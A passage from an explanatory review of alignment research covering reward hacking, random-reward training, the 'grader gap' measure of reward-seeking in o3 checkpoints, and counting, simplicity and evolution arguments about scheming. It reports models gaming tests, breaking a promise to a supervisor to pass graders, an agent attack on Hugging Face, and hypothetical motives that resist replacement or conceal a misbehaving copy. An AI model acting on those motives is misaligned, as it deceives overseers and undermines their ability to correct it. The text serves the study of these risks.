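It is also unclear how much the result supports Turner's account of reward. One commenter separated two claims. The first, that training on a piece of reasoning makes that reasoning more common, is nearly certain, because the reasoning was part of the text the model learned to produce. The experiment did not test the second, that rewarding an answer strengthens whatever hidden computation led to it. Several readers asked for a version trained on the answers without the reasoning, which would have helped to separate the two.

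The researchers confirmed the effect only in this one coding environment and its multiple-choice variant, and they say it is almost certainly not why leading models hack today. The training was also a short round of fine-tuning on a fixed set of examples. In continuing reinforcement learning with a perfect grader, the model's new hacks would score badly and training would make them rarer again. The experiment therefore shows that correct labels do not guarantee good reasoning, but not that long training on correct rewards ends in hacking. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* uses the same prompt swap in reverse as a remedy.

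### Rewards that carry no information

The importance of a model's starting point is clearest when the reward is unrelated to the task. If the grader assigns rewards by coin toss, good and bad attempts are equally likely to score above average and the average policy-gradient update is zero, so random rewards should teach the model nothing.

In 2025, Shao and colleagues reported large gains from random rewards. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), these rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, by 21.4 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse, and Qwen's gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition.

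One explanation is clipping, which limits how much a probability can change in one update. Suppose no probability can rise by more than 20% of its current value. An output with a probability of 1% can then rise only to 1.2%. For an output with a probability of 90%, the limit would be 108%, which no probability can reach. Clipping therefore holds back gains for rare outputs but not for common ones, so even random rewards can make a model do more of what it already does most. For this Qwen model, that included reasoning in the style of computer code, which helped it with mathematics.

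*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) instead attributes the gains mainly to contamination, meaning the model had seen the test problems in pretraining. Given the first 60% of a problem's text, the Qwen model could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1-8B. On new problems that the model could not have seen, only correct rewards consistently improved performance. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) finds the same signs of contamination in the newer Qwen3-8B but no memorisation effect in Llama or OLMo.

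Contamination may be only part of the explanation. *Checking the Checkers* also describes work that found gains in models outside the Qwen family and calculated that the bias from clipping is too small to matter much. That work attributes the difference to how strong the model already is. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes other experiments, which found that random rewards do not reliably improve reasoning and can damage it. The studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings, so their results are hard to compare.

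*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) applied correct and random rewards to copies of models saved at different points in pretraining. In one series of twelve copies, neither kind of reward changed the results of the earliest, presumably because there was no useful behaviour to reinforce. Correct rewards improved all the others in every comparison. Random rewards improved results in 28 of 96 comparisons and worsened them in 59.

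Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so all the explanations for the Qwen result depend on abilities or memorised answers that the model acquired earlier. Some successes of reinforcement learning are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that the reward taught the model something new. A model that improves after training on a well-designed reward may have learned from that reward, or the training may only have made it more likely to use an ability it already had. Training a second copy of the original model on random rewards helps to distinguish these possibilities.

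### How far training moves the model

On-policy training, in which a model learns from its own attempts, tends to produce a model close to the starting one. The model that solves a task by one method in 20% of attempts and by another in 10% illustrates why. Many policies would always solve the task. A common measure of how far each is from the starting model is the KL divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of an attempt's new probability to its old one, averaged over the new policy's attempts.

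| New policy | Distance from the starting model, in bits |
|---|---|
| Both methods, in the original 2-to-1 proportion | 1.7 |
| Only the second method | 3.3 |
| Only a method that the starting model uses once in 10,000 attempts | 13.3 |

Of all the policies that always succeed, the first is the closest to the starting model. Its distance is log₂(1/0.3) bits, and any other always-successful policy has that distance plus its own divergence from the first policy, which is never negative. A simple form of on-policy training, in which the model repeatedly imitates its own successful attempts, has this closest policy as its target, because discarding the failures leaves the successes in their original proportions. The policy gradient widens the lead of the more common method but still stays fairly close to the starting model. At 99% success it is 1.9 bits away, compared with a minimum of 1.6 bits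 for that success rate.

Fine-tuning on someone else's answers has no such tendency. If every example uses the one-in-10,000 method, training moves the model towards that method, however far it is from the model's current behaviour.

*The Path Not Taken* reports that reinforcement learning with checkable answers barely rotated the main directions of the model's weights, while supervised fine-tuning targeted them. It attributes this to three things: on-policy training limits how much behaviour changes at each step, the structure of the pretrained network steers changes away from those directions, and the limited precision of stored numbers hides many of the smallest changes. This would also explain why models forget less of their earlier training during reinforcement learning than during supervised fine-tuning.

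Staying close to the starting model protects good habits from pretraining, but also bad ones that do not lower the reward. It is a weak safeguard against a hack that earns more reward, because each update starts where the last one ended and small changes add up, as they did for Qwen2.5-7B in Countdown-Code.

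## Does reinforcement learning produce reward-seeking?

Turner and the critic disagreed partly about how often real models reason about their graders, which neither of them could measure. In July 2026, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research published a way to measure something close to this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. The paper defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. The grader can be the scorer in training, the scorer in a later test, or a monitor watching the model at work. The definition applies whether the model wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding retraining.

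### Seeking reward and hacking it

Reward-seeking is easy to confuse with reward hacking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, separates them with an example of each combination:

| | Does the task as intended | Exploits the scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't think about the grader | solves a coding problem normally | circles in the lagoon in CoastRunners |
| Reasons about the grader | could fake the tests, but expects a grader to notice | fakes the tests, expecting a higher reward |

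The boat-racing program hacked its reward without seeking it, because it had no concept of a grader. A coding model could likewise learn the habit of marking difficult tests to be skipped. A reward-seeker can behave well for as long as it expects good behaviour to score well, but its behaviour may change once it expects the grader to be absent or easy to fool.

A model can also be a reward-seeker in some settings and not in others. For example, it might respond to the user in ordinary conversation but think about graders in coding tasks that resemble its training. Højmark and colleagues therefore limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested.

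### Why ordinary tests miss it

A reward-seeker that correctly guesses that a test rewards honesty will behave honestly, so the test won't expose it. This makes it harder to detect than the CoinRun agent that had learned to go right, which researchers exposed by moving the coin.

Reading a model's reasoning only partly reveals whether it is seeking reward. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two training checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 reasoned openly about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts, but their final actions targeted the grader in 39% to 42%, so some of those actions came without open reasoning about the grader. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading. With Claude Fable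 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This is better evidence than detection alone that the model was using the representation, although a model can be aware of a grader without putting the grader's preferences first.

An obvious way to test for reward-seeking is to tell a model in its prompt that its grader wants one thing and its user another. But models can recognise this as a test, as GPT-5.5 did in one case where it wrote the code the user preferred. Another model said it should side with the user because graders would reward that. Anyone who only counted its choices would have mistaken reward-seeking for loyalty to the user.

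### The grader gap

Højmark and colleagues put the information into the models' parameters instead of the prompt. They fine-tuned the models on thousands of invented documents, including news articles, company memos and academic papers, that described what a grader and another party preferred. In one set, OpenAI's grader preferred list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, while users preferred ordinary loops. The documents never described how an AI model behaved, because the models being trained might have copied that behaviour.

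In early trials, the researchers described only one party's preference. This failed because a model could infer another party's preference from it. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required list comprehensions, concluded that the leadership would want to follow the law, and started using them. A model that wanted to please users could similarly infer their preferences from the grader's. The final method therefore gives the two parties conflicting preferences.

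It also uses two copies of the model, so that a preference the model already had doesn't distort the result. One copy learns that the grader G wants a feature f and the other party D wants its opposite, and the second copy learns the reverse. If R is the share of answers that contain f, then

grader gap = R(G wants f, D wants the opposite) − R(G wants the opposite, D wants f)

Suppose a model uses list comprehensions 70% of the time when the grader wants them and users don't, and 40% of the time when the preferences are swapped. Its grader gap is 30 percentage points. A model that followed users' preferences more often than the grader's would have a negative gap. A gap of zero is harder to interpret, because the model may give both parties' preferences equal weight, ignore both, or fail to recall the documents while it works.

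The researchers mostly report the gap in log-odds, because a rate already near 0% or 100% can't move much further even if the model's preference is strong.

### Four checkpoints of o3

They applied the method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run that built up o3's capabilities and included no safety training. They used three features of coding style and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership, and an invented European regulation that they expected the model to care about least. They fine-tuned a copy of each checkpoint for every combination of the three features, six pairs of parties, and two directions of preference, which made 36 copies per checkpoint. They tested every copy on 14 sets of coding tasks.

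On average, the later checkpoints sided with the grader more strongly than the earlier ones did, whichever party opposed it. When the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and the leadership, how strongly the checkpoints favored one over the other changed much less.

That contrast could also arise if the later checkpoints were simply better at remembering the documents. An existing preference for the grader would then show up more strongly, while a preference near zero would stay near zero. Højmark and colleagues examined this and several other explanations, including longer reasoning, and concluded that none adequately accounts for the rise.

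The rise was clear on short Python problems, but results were mixed on ordinary programming exercises and on coding tasks that involved an ethical dilemma. Ten of the 14 sets put the model in situations such as deciding whether to falsify a report. The researchers included these because they expected ambiguous situations to make models think more about grading, so the average may overstate the effect on routine programming.

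### Keeping a promise

Coding style is harmless, so the researchers repeated the experiment with honesty. One set of documents said that OpenAI's grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while its leadership demanded honesty, and the other set swapped these two demands. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then needed it to finish its task. The table gives the share of about 300 attempts in which the model broke its promise.

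| Checkpoint | Told that the grader rewards completion | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap in log-odds rose from about 0.7 to 4.2. In one transcript, which the researchers chose as a striking example, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader ran unit tests, which would fail if the checkpoint gave up honestly. It made the promise and used the tool anyway.

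The late checkpoint had broken the promise about as often before reading the documents, so the 87% does not mean that they taught it to lie. The big change came from the documents in which the grader rewarded honesty. In those documents the leadership wanted the task finished, so a model that put its developers first would have had no new reason to keep the promise. The early checkpoint broke the promise much less often after reading either set, perhaps because both sets drew attention to honesty.

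A second test, in which the model had to falsify regulatory reports or face bad consequences, also showed a small gap early in training and a large one late. This is strong evidence that the late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it predicted the grader would reward. But the evidence comes from one training run and from short, artificial tasks, and these checkpoints had not had the safety training that OpenAI gives its released models.

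### Models with known aims

To validate their method, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short Python problems, each copy sided with the party it had learned to please. On the other three sets of tasks, the copy trained to please users slightly favoured the grader over users, though less than the original model did. The researchers attribute this to weak training, because the original model already leaned towards the grader and this copy had learned its new aim least reliably.

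A more independent check used two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained by reinforcement learning on coding tasks where they could edit the tests, which both learned to do. On list comprehensions in short Python problems, the average grader gap was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for Redwood's version. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, it rose only from 2 points to 15. Redwood already had the impression that its version of gpt-oss had become reward-seeking faster and more openly than its version of Kimi.

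The invented documents didn't mention editing tests, so a model that had learned only to edit tests would have had no reason to give more weight to the grader's preferences about loops. The training had apparently taught something broader. The result also shows that the method can detect reward-seeking in models other than OpenAI's unreleased checkpoints.

### The attempt on Olmo 3

In December 2026, during a course in AI safety research, vigji tried to repeat the main finding on Olmo 3 but did not find the effect. Olmo 3 suits this test because its developers publish checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with checkable answers.

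Olmo's training may really have produced less reward-seeking. o3 probably went through far more reinforcement learning than Olmo, and a less capable model may gain little from guessing what its grader will reward. The graders could also matter, because a model has little reason to think about a grader that makes few exploitable mistakes.

But the measurement may also have failed. Højmark and colleagues revised their documents and training method many times before getting reliable results, and they warn that a null result on a new model could come from a poor set-up. Their models sometimes answered correctly when asked about an invented preference but did not act on it while programming. A model may also have no clear idea of the parties in the documents, which could partly explain Kimi's small gap, since its documents were about OpenAI. A null result on Olmo would be more convincing if the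 same documents produced a large gap in a copy deliberately trained to please its grader.

Meinke, who supervised the o3 study, thinks that current models have converged on reward-seeking. His example is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Training had presumably never rewarded them for breaking into another company, so he argues that they worked out the attack from a general pursuit of high scores. Their search for ways to deceive the scorer fits this account, but agents whose goal was just to pass the test by any means might have done something similar. The Olmo result is also a reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking.

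### Selection for what earns reward

If the rise in o3's reasoning about the grader is real, something in the training must have favoured it. The simplest explanation is the behavioural selection model, in which reinforcement learning makes any pattern of reasoning that correlates with high reward more common. This follows from the policy gradient, which would reinforce reasoning about the grader in the same way that it reinforces a hack, if that reasoning tends to occur in high-reward attempts.

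Reasoning about the grader does not have to win out, however long training lasts, because separate habits for each kind of task can earn just as much. In *Physics of RL*, Meinke's toy model of this competition, three quantities largely decide the outcome:

- The skill gap is the difference in average reward between attempts that reason about the grader and attempts that rely on a habit.
- Learnability is how fast each approach improves with practice. An approach gets practice only when the model uses it, so an early lead tends to grow.
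- Transfer is how much practice in one environment, meaning one kind of training task, changes what the model does in others.

When a model is trained in a single environment, reward-seeking can become dominant if it starts with an advantage over the competing habit and the habit improves slowly. It can also become dominant without an initial advantage if it improves quickly enough to overtake the habit.

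A simplified calculation shows that adding environments changes the competition between reasoning about the grader and acting from habit. Suppose attempts that reason about the grader succeed 90% of the time and habitual attempts succeed 50% of the time, but practice steadily closes this gap over 100 training steps. If 1% of attempts reason about the grader at the start, the policy-gradient formula for two actions, with a step size of 1, raises that share to only about 1.6% by the time the success rates are equal.

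Now suppose there are many such environments, and practice at reasoning about the grader in one carries over fully to the others, while each habit helps only in its own environment. The push towards the reasoning is then multiplied by the number of environments, but each habit improves no faster than before. The table shows how many environments it takes for the reasoning to appear in half of all attempts before the habits catch up.

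| Starting share of attempts that reason about the grader | Environments needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 251 |

If the reasoning starts out ten times rarer, it needs roughly ten times as many environments. The relationship is similar in Meinke's fuller model, where the boundary between the two outcomes is nearly a straight line on logarithmic axes. Reward-seeking also became more likely as variety grew in simulations where the environments differed in similarity and difficulty, under the same assumptions about advantage and transfer. This prediction is awkward for designers because varied training is the usual remedy for goal misgeneralisation.

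One commenter objected that if reasoning about the grader works only when a model also has the skills each task requires, training may do better to develop those skills directly. The commenter added that arithmetic also transfers widely but isn't a form of reward-seeking. The intended solution can be as general as reward-seeking. "Do what the user asked" applies in nearly every environment, so training on varied environments would also favor it over narrow habits. Whether training favors that rule or "do what the grader rewards" depends less on the number of environments than on how often the grader's errors make the second rule earn more reward.

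Meinke proposes testing the model on small language models, where researchers can set the skill gap and the starting probability themselves. He thinks analysing an existing commercial training run would be hopelessly difficult because nobody could check the assumptions one at a time.

### Separating the pressures on a trait

A trait can become more common in one environment because of what happens in another, and the policy gradient provides a way to keep track of this. Let pᵢ be the share of attempts in environment i that show the trait, and dⱼ the extra reward that attempts with the trait earn in environment j. For a small training step of size η,

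change in pᵢ ≈ η × sum over all environments j of (dⱼ × Kᵢⱼ + Sᵢⱼ)

Kᵢⱼ measures transfer, or how much a parameter change that makes the trait more common in j also makes it more common in i. Sᵢⱼ measures how much parameter changes that make the model better at the tasks in j, with or without the trait, make the trait more or less common in i as a side effect.

Suppose a model trains on coding and conversation. Reasoning about the grader raises the reward by 0.2 in coding but lowers it by 0.05 in conversation, perhaps because it makes the answers stilted. Let K be 1 within each environment and 0.5 between the two, and ignore side effects. The pressure on this reasoning is 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.175 in coding and −0.05 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05 in conversation. The reasoning therefore becomes more common in conversation even though it lowers the reward there, and someone who looked only at the conversation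 data could not explain why.

On 3 December 2026, Apollo Research and co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring such pressures. Arguments about why a trait spreads had been mostly verbal, and the framework is meant to give the two sides quantities they can measure and compare. The researchers tested it in several reinforcement learning set-ups.

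The framework predicts that for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. For example, if designers divide the same number of training steps among 100 environments instead of one, a habit that helps in only one of them gets a hundredth of the practice, while a strategy that helps in all of them gets as much as before. This agrees with the toy model, but the prediction applies to general strategies as a class and doesn't establish that the general strategy will be reward-seeking rather than an intended one.

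### Reward-seekers and their relatives

The o3 results also don't show exactly what motivated the model. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives would perform about equally well in training, for the same reasons. It calls these motives fitness-seeking because each aims at something close to what determines whether training keeps a pattern of behaviour.

The classic reward-seeker wants a high reward for the current episode, the set of actions that share a score. A model could instead care only about the return on its current action, which is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow it:

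Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Language models usually get one reward at the end of an episode. In that case, a model that seeks reward for the whole episode behaves the same as one that seeks reward only for its current action. The two behave differently if a supervisor adjusts the score of each action separately. A model that cares only about one action might be safer, because seizing control of anything important in a single action would be nearly impossible.

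An influence-seeker is a model whose goal is to be the one developers end up using, even if this means giving up reward now. A schemer seeks that influence to achieve a further long-term goal. Redwood Research thinks the schemer's extra step of reasoning might fade during training, because a model that pursues influence directly can score just as well without it.

On an ordinary coding test, all of these models would try to please the grader, so a large grader gap does not distinguish between them. An honest test might, in which developers give the model full control of its own weights and training in an isolated environment and truthfully tell it so. Another useful case is a model that monitors a copy of itself and sees the copy misbehave.

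| Motive | Offered maximum reward, at the risk of replacement | Sees a copy of itself misbehave |
|---|---|---|
| Reward on the episode | takes it | reports the copy, expecting a reward |
| Return on the action | takes it, if that action gets the credit | reports the copy, expecting a reward |
| Influence in deployment | declines, to stay in use | may stay silent, since a report could get both withdrawn |
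| Scheming | declines, to protect its long-term goal | may stay silent, to protect a possible ally |

These predictions are about pure cases, and real models will probably have mixed motives. A reward-seeker with a small desire for long-term power would choose almost the same way in an honest test, because the immediate reward is so large, but it could undermine its developers when it was unlikely to be caught. Some reward-seekers might always act as though they were in training, however strong the evidence that they weren't. Others might act on their other motives once they were confident that nobody was grading them, so a model with some desire to be helpful could behave better than it did under supervision.

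An honest test works only if the model believes the offer, and the model has reason to suspect that developers will interrupt the test and train away whatever behavior they see. If developers do this regularly, the model might stop taking such offers. That could mean it no longer believes them, or that training has replaced a reward-seeker with an influence-seeker, which is harder to detect.

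## Arguments that the intended goal is an unlikely outcome

Højmark and colleagues measured what a few checkpoints had learned. Other researchers argue that the intended goal is an unlikely result of training, whatever the model. Most of these arguments predate the experiments of 2025 and 2026, which make some of the premises easier to judge.

### Counting the goals that fit

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) consider an AI that has learned to paint a barn red. It may care about red barns, or it may prefer smooth arm movements, approving looks or bright colours. Any of these motives would get the barn painted. According to the counting argument, the intended motive is unlikely because it is only one of very many that would lead to the same behaviour.

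Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, sets out a more careful version about schemers, models that do well in training as a way to gain power later:

1. A model that does well without scheming needs a fairly specific goal. If the reward is for collecting gold coins, it must want gold coins, something that nearly always goes with them, or the reward itself.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal. Whether it wants paperclips, staples or happiness, it has the same reason to do well in training, which is to keep that goal intact until it can act on it.
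3. Among models that score well, schemers therefore outnumber the rest.
4. So, other things being equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

Almost any goal could motivate a model to scheme, but only if scheming would help achieve that goal, and Carlsmith has doubts about whether it would. Training keeps adjusting a model after it starts to scheme. A schemer earns the same reward whether it wants paperclips or staples, so its goal could drift from one to the other, and a model that foresaw this would have less reason to scheme. A model too weak to escape would also have to rely on later models sharing its aims.

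Most critics object to the last step, from "there are more schemers" to "training will probably produce one". Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, point out that the same step would prove that neural networks never generalise. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible answers, so an enormous number of functions fit all the examples. If each function were equally likely, the network would get about one new problem in 20,000 right, but such networks do generalise.

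Networks generalise even though they are also able to fit their training data without doing so. Belrose and Pope describe work by Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for fitting the training data and failing on other data. The resulting networks had near-perfect training scores but got less than 53% of new cases right, where guessing would give 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5%, although many of the bad solutions lay close to the one it found.

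Several commenters on Belrose and Pope's essay replied that it should have counted parameter settings instead. More settings produce a simple function than a complicated one, so counting them would favour functions that generalise. On this view, a counting argument should weight each goal by the network's inductive bias.

### How a weighting can reverse the verdict

Suppose 1,024 goals fit the training data equally well and one of them is the intended goal. If all are equally likely, the intended goal has a 0.1% chance. Now suppose that a goal's probability halves with every extra bit needed to specify it, given what the model already knows. The bits in this table are invented:

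| Intended goal | The 1,023 rivals | Chance of the intended goal |
|---|---|---|
| equal weights | equal weights | 0.1% |
| 10 bits | 25 bits each | 97% |
| 10 bits | 20 bits each | 50% |
| 10 bits | one at 8 bits, the rest at 25 | 20% |

If N rival goals each take b more bits to specify than the intended goal, they are together more likely than it only when b is less than log₂ N. A thousand rivals that each take 15 extra bits are therefore together much less likely than the intended goal, while a single rival that takes 2 fewer bits is four times as likely. For a language model, that single rival might be "do what the grader will reward".

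Weighting goals by simplicity does not always make the intended goal likely, even when there is no simple alternative. If the number of possible goals doubles with each extra bit of complexity, that growth cancels the fall in each goal's weight, as happened with functions in Mingard and colleagues' random networks.

Carlsmith gives another reason not to put much weight on large counts. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemers for every non-schemer. If each step of gradient descent can rule out half of the remaining goals, 100 steps are enough to overcome those odds, and a large training run may take more than a million steps. This reasoning applies only if non-schemers earn more reward or have some other advantage in training.

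*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) adds that "equally likely" has no fixed meaning until someone specifies how to describe the possibilities. Its example is Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the chance that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The answer is 1/3 if the chord joins two random points on the circle, 1/2 if it crosses a random radius at right angles at a random point, and 1/4 if its midpoint is a random point inside the circle. Someone who counts goals must likewise choose whether to count sentences, parameter settings or patterns of behaviour.

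One commenter answered that friendly goals would be rare under almost any description. The post's author replied that of all the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, probably very few would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs easily. The outcome depends on how the selection process works, which a count of the possibilities leaves out.

Carlsmith makes a "hazy" counting argument that scheming deserves substantial weight, because many paths seem to lead a model to become a schemer and we know of no strong reason why training would avoid them all. The argument doesn't assume that every outcome is equally likely. If a city has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, that ratio is weak evidence of where Bob ate when nobody knows which food he prefers. Carlsmith estimates a roughly 25% chance of scheming in a goal-directed model that is somewhat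 more capable than a human, understands its situation and was trained by standard methods.

Belrose and Pope think the hazy version fails for the same reason as the strict one, because it too would once have made overfitting look likely. They put the chance of scheming arising by itself at perhaps 0.1% or less. Their addition example is a decisive objection to equal weighting, but it doesn't support a figure that low. Good performance on new sums shows that networks favour some functions that generalise over others that don't. It doesn't directly show which of two goals a network will favour when both lead to the same answers.

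### Three models that behave alike

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger (2022) tries to work out what the inductive bias would favour. A model is deceptively aligned if it looks aligned in training because it is trying to, for the sake of some other goal. This is close to what Carlsmith calls scheming, and narrower than dishonesty. For example, a model that copies a common human bug when it could write the correct code is dishonest in Hubinger's sense but not deceptively aligned.

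Hubinger assumes training so varied that a model can succeed only if it fully understands what its designers want. Three kinds of model would then score perfectly:

| Model | Why it does well in training | What its parameters must specify |
|---|---|---|
| Has internalised the goal | wants what the designers want | the whole goal |
| Points to the goal | wants to find out what the designers want and do it | a reliable way to find out |
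| Feigns the goal | wants something else later | any long-term goal |

Hubinger borrows an analogy about people who follow the Bible. Jesus follows it because he shares God's values, Martin Luther because he wants to obey its instructions, whatever they are, and Blaise Pascal because he wants to avoid hell.

Which of the three solutions training produces may depend on path dependence, which is how much the final solution depends on the starting point and the order of training. Hubinger considers the two extremes separately and concludes that deception is the most likely result in both.

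### If only the finished model matters

When path dependence is low, similar training runs all end at much the same solution, so only the properties of the finished model count. Each step of Hubinger's argument for this case depends on something that nobody has measured:

1. Training favours models that are simple to specify and quick to run. Hubinger says that other biases certainly exist, and their relative strengths are unknown.
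2. The three models differ in complexity only in their goals, because all of them need the same knowledge of the world and the same ability to plan. Carlsmith objects that a schemer may need extra parameters for the reasoning that scheming involves. Their number is unknown.
3. The feigning model has the simplest goal. The designers' goal may be complicated, and even a pointer to it has to be accurate, but a feigning model can use the simplest long-term goal there is. The size of the saving is unknown.
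4. The feigning model is slower, because it must first work out that pleasing its designers serves its own goal. Hubinger expects simplicity to matter more than speed, but the exchange rate between them is unknown.

Carlsmith argues that the saving in step 3 is tiny. Any capable model has to represent the designers' goal somewhere, so the feigning model saves only the information needed to point to it. Even if a model had 2⁵⁰ concepts, about a million billion, 50 bits would be enough to pick out any one of them. At one parameter per bit, that is 50 parameters in a trillion-parameter model.

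Fifty bits is a negligible part of the model's capacity, but if every bit halves a goal's probability, it makes the intended goal about 10¹⁵ times less likely. The feigning model's advantage could be canceled if feigning slightly worsens its performance. If training works like Bayesian learning and the extra reasoning raises the feigning model's loss by 0.001 per example, a 50-bit advantage is gone after about 35,000 examples. If feigning doesn't worsen performance, the advantage never disappears.

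Hubinger also treats the size of the gap as an open question. A modest change to training might close a gap of 10 bits, but a gap of 10,000 bits might require developers to rethink how they train models.

The evidence that speed matters little is indirect. Hubinger cites results from translation networks of different sizes. The networks just large enough to fit the training data did worst on new data. But a network's size is a poor measure of how much reasoning it does. Current models can reason briefly or at length without changing size, and developers can penalize them for reasoning longer.

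Carlsmith also doubts the simplicity argument's predictions. If training selected only for the simplest long-term goal, a model trained to collect gold coins might end up with the goal of maximising hydrogen, which played no part in its training. If goals that were prominent in training are simpler for the model to adopt, that also favours the intended goal and reward-seeking, because both were especially prominent.

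### If the route matters

When path dependence is high, what matters is how easily gradient descent can reach each kind of model. Hubinger's argument for this case describes a sequence of changes during training:

1. The model first learns rough proxies for the goal, such as "go right" for reaching a coin, while it also learns about the world.
2. It comes to understand its own training before its proxies are perfect, because each improvement to a proxy earns less than the one before. The model would internalise the goal only if the proxies became perfect first.
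3. The model then knows more about what its designers want than its proxies put to use. Gradient descent can raise the reward by connecting the model's behaviour to this knowledge.
4. It can do so by building a pointer to the designers' goal or by turning the proxies into long-term goals. Hubinger thinks the second change is much shorter, because the model's existing ability to plan does the rest.
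5. Once the model is feigning, its reward no longer depends on which long-term goal it has, so training stops correcting that goal.

The order in step 2 depends on how quickly the model's proxies and knowledge improve, which nobody has measured in a large model. Hubinger accepts that a model could learn a simple goal perfectly before it understands its training. This is one reason Hubinger expects that pretraining alone, which has the simple objective of predicting text, won't produce deceptive models.

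The comparison in step 4 is the most important and the least certain. To show why a pointer is hard to build, Hubinger gives the example of a duckling that treats the first thing it sees as its mother. This rule usually works, but it fails when the duckling is raised by people. Gradient descent would have to find and fix many such errors in a model's pointer, whereas a feigning model would correct itself as soon as it learned what its designers wanted.

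Carlsmith questions whether only a small change is needed to give a model long-term goals. Gradient descent works in small steps, each of which has to improve the reward, and a goal that reaches slightly further into the future may bring no benefit until the model also reasons that seeking reward in training would serve that goal. If the model's motives are a messy set of habits, there may be no single goal to extend, and redirecting those habits towards reward in the current episode could be easier than creating a long-term goal. Before the model understands its training, gradient descent will also remove a long-term goal that leads the model to give up reward now.

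The evidence on path dependence is mixed. In 2022 Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence, partly because Mingard and colleagues had found that trained networks closely matched randomly sampled ones. As evidence for high path dependence, Hubinger cited copies of BERT, an early language model, that generalised very differently after fine-tuning on the same data. Yang and Park's city models also suggest high path dependence, at least on unfamiliar examples, where the three kinds of model would behave differently.

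### Contraception and the evolution analogy

Another argument starts from the one process known to have produced minds like ours:

1. Natural selection favoured human ancestors only for passing on their genes.
2. It did not give people a desire to pass on their genes. It gave them other desires that used to have that effect, such as the desire for sex.
3. When circumstances changed, those desires led to behaviour that selection would have penalised, such as using contraception.
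4. Gradient descent also selects by results alone, so it will also produce desires that go with reward in training and lead elsewhere later.

Yudkowsky made the point about contraception in an older essay, now on Read the Sequences, where he observes that the brain makes sex pleasurable without checking whether it can lead to children. In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares use evolution to argue that developers will not get what they train for. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another part of the book's supplement, concludes that an AI will probably steer towards something people would find pointless and alien, with human extinction as a side effect.

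Belrose and Pope argue that selection doesn't have to install exactly the right desire. They discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's question of whether a frog that snaps at flies is aiming at flies or at small black dots. Natural selection can't distinguish the two aims where nearly all the dots are flies. They think there is no precise hidden aim to get wrong. Evolution only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet, and gradient descent has the same kind of task, which is easier than installing an exact desire.

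That answer works for the frog but less well for contraception, because contraception changed people's behaviour. South Korea's fertility rate has fallen as low as about 0.7 children per woman, however one describes the parents' desires. The situations an AI is "likely to meet" include those after training, which may be as new to it as contraception was to people.

The comparison with gradient descent in step 4 faces more serious objections. Evolution shaped people's desires only indirectly. As Carlsmith notes, it selected genomes that build brains, and the brains then learned what to value. A genome of about three billion letters is far too short to specify the roughly hundred trillion connections in a brain. Gradient descent, by contrast, changes the model's own parameters at every step. Early humans also had no concept of genetic fitness for evolution to connect to their behaviour, while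 a language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people want.

Defenders can reply that people have now had the concept of genetic fitness for decades and still don't pursue it. This shows that having the concept is not enough, but selection has had only a few generations to act since people acquired it. Carlsmith suggests imagining that technology stays as it is while selection continues for far longer. The people who come to dominate might value genetic fitness for its own sake (loosely analogous to reward-seeking or the intended goal), want as many children as possible (a misgeneralised goal), or have children as a means to some long-term project (scheming). The use of contraception today doesn't by itself show which of these motivations would become most common.

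Some critics think selective breeding is a better analogy than evolution, because developers, like breeders, can look at the results and choose what to select for. People have bred dogs that are friendly in houses and cities unlike anything their wild ancestors knew. But breeders have also produced flat-faced dogs that struggle to breathe, so choosing a trait deliberately does not prevent side effects. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects more broadly that Yudkowsky and Soares offer an analogy instead of a theory that data could refute. Evolution is a real example of selection producing unintended desires, but one example isn't enough to estimate how often gradient descent will do the same.

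### Human concepts learned before the rewards

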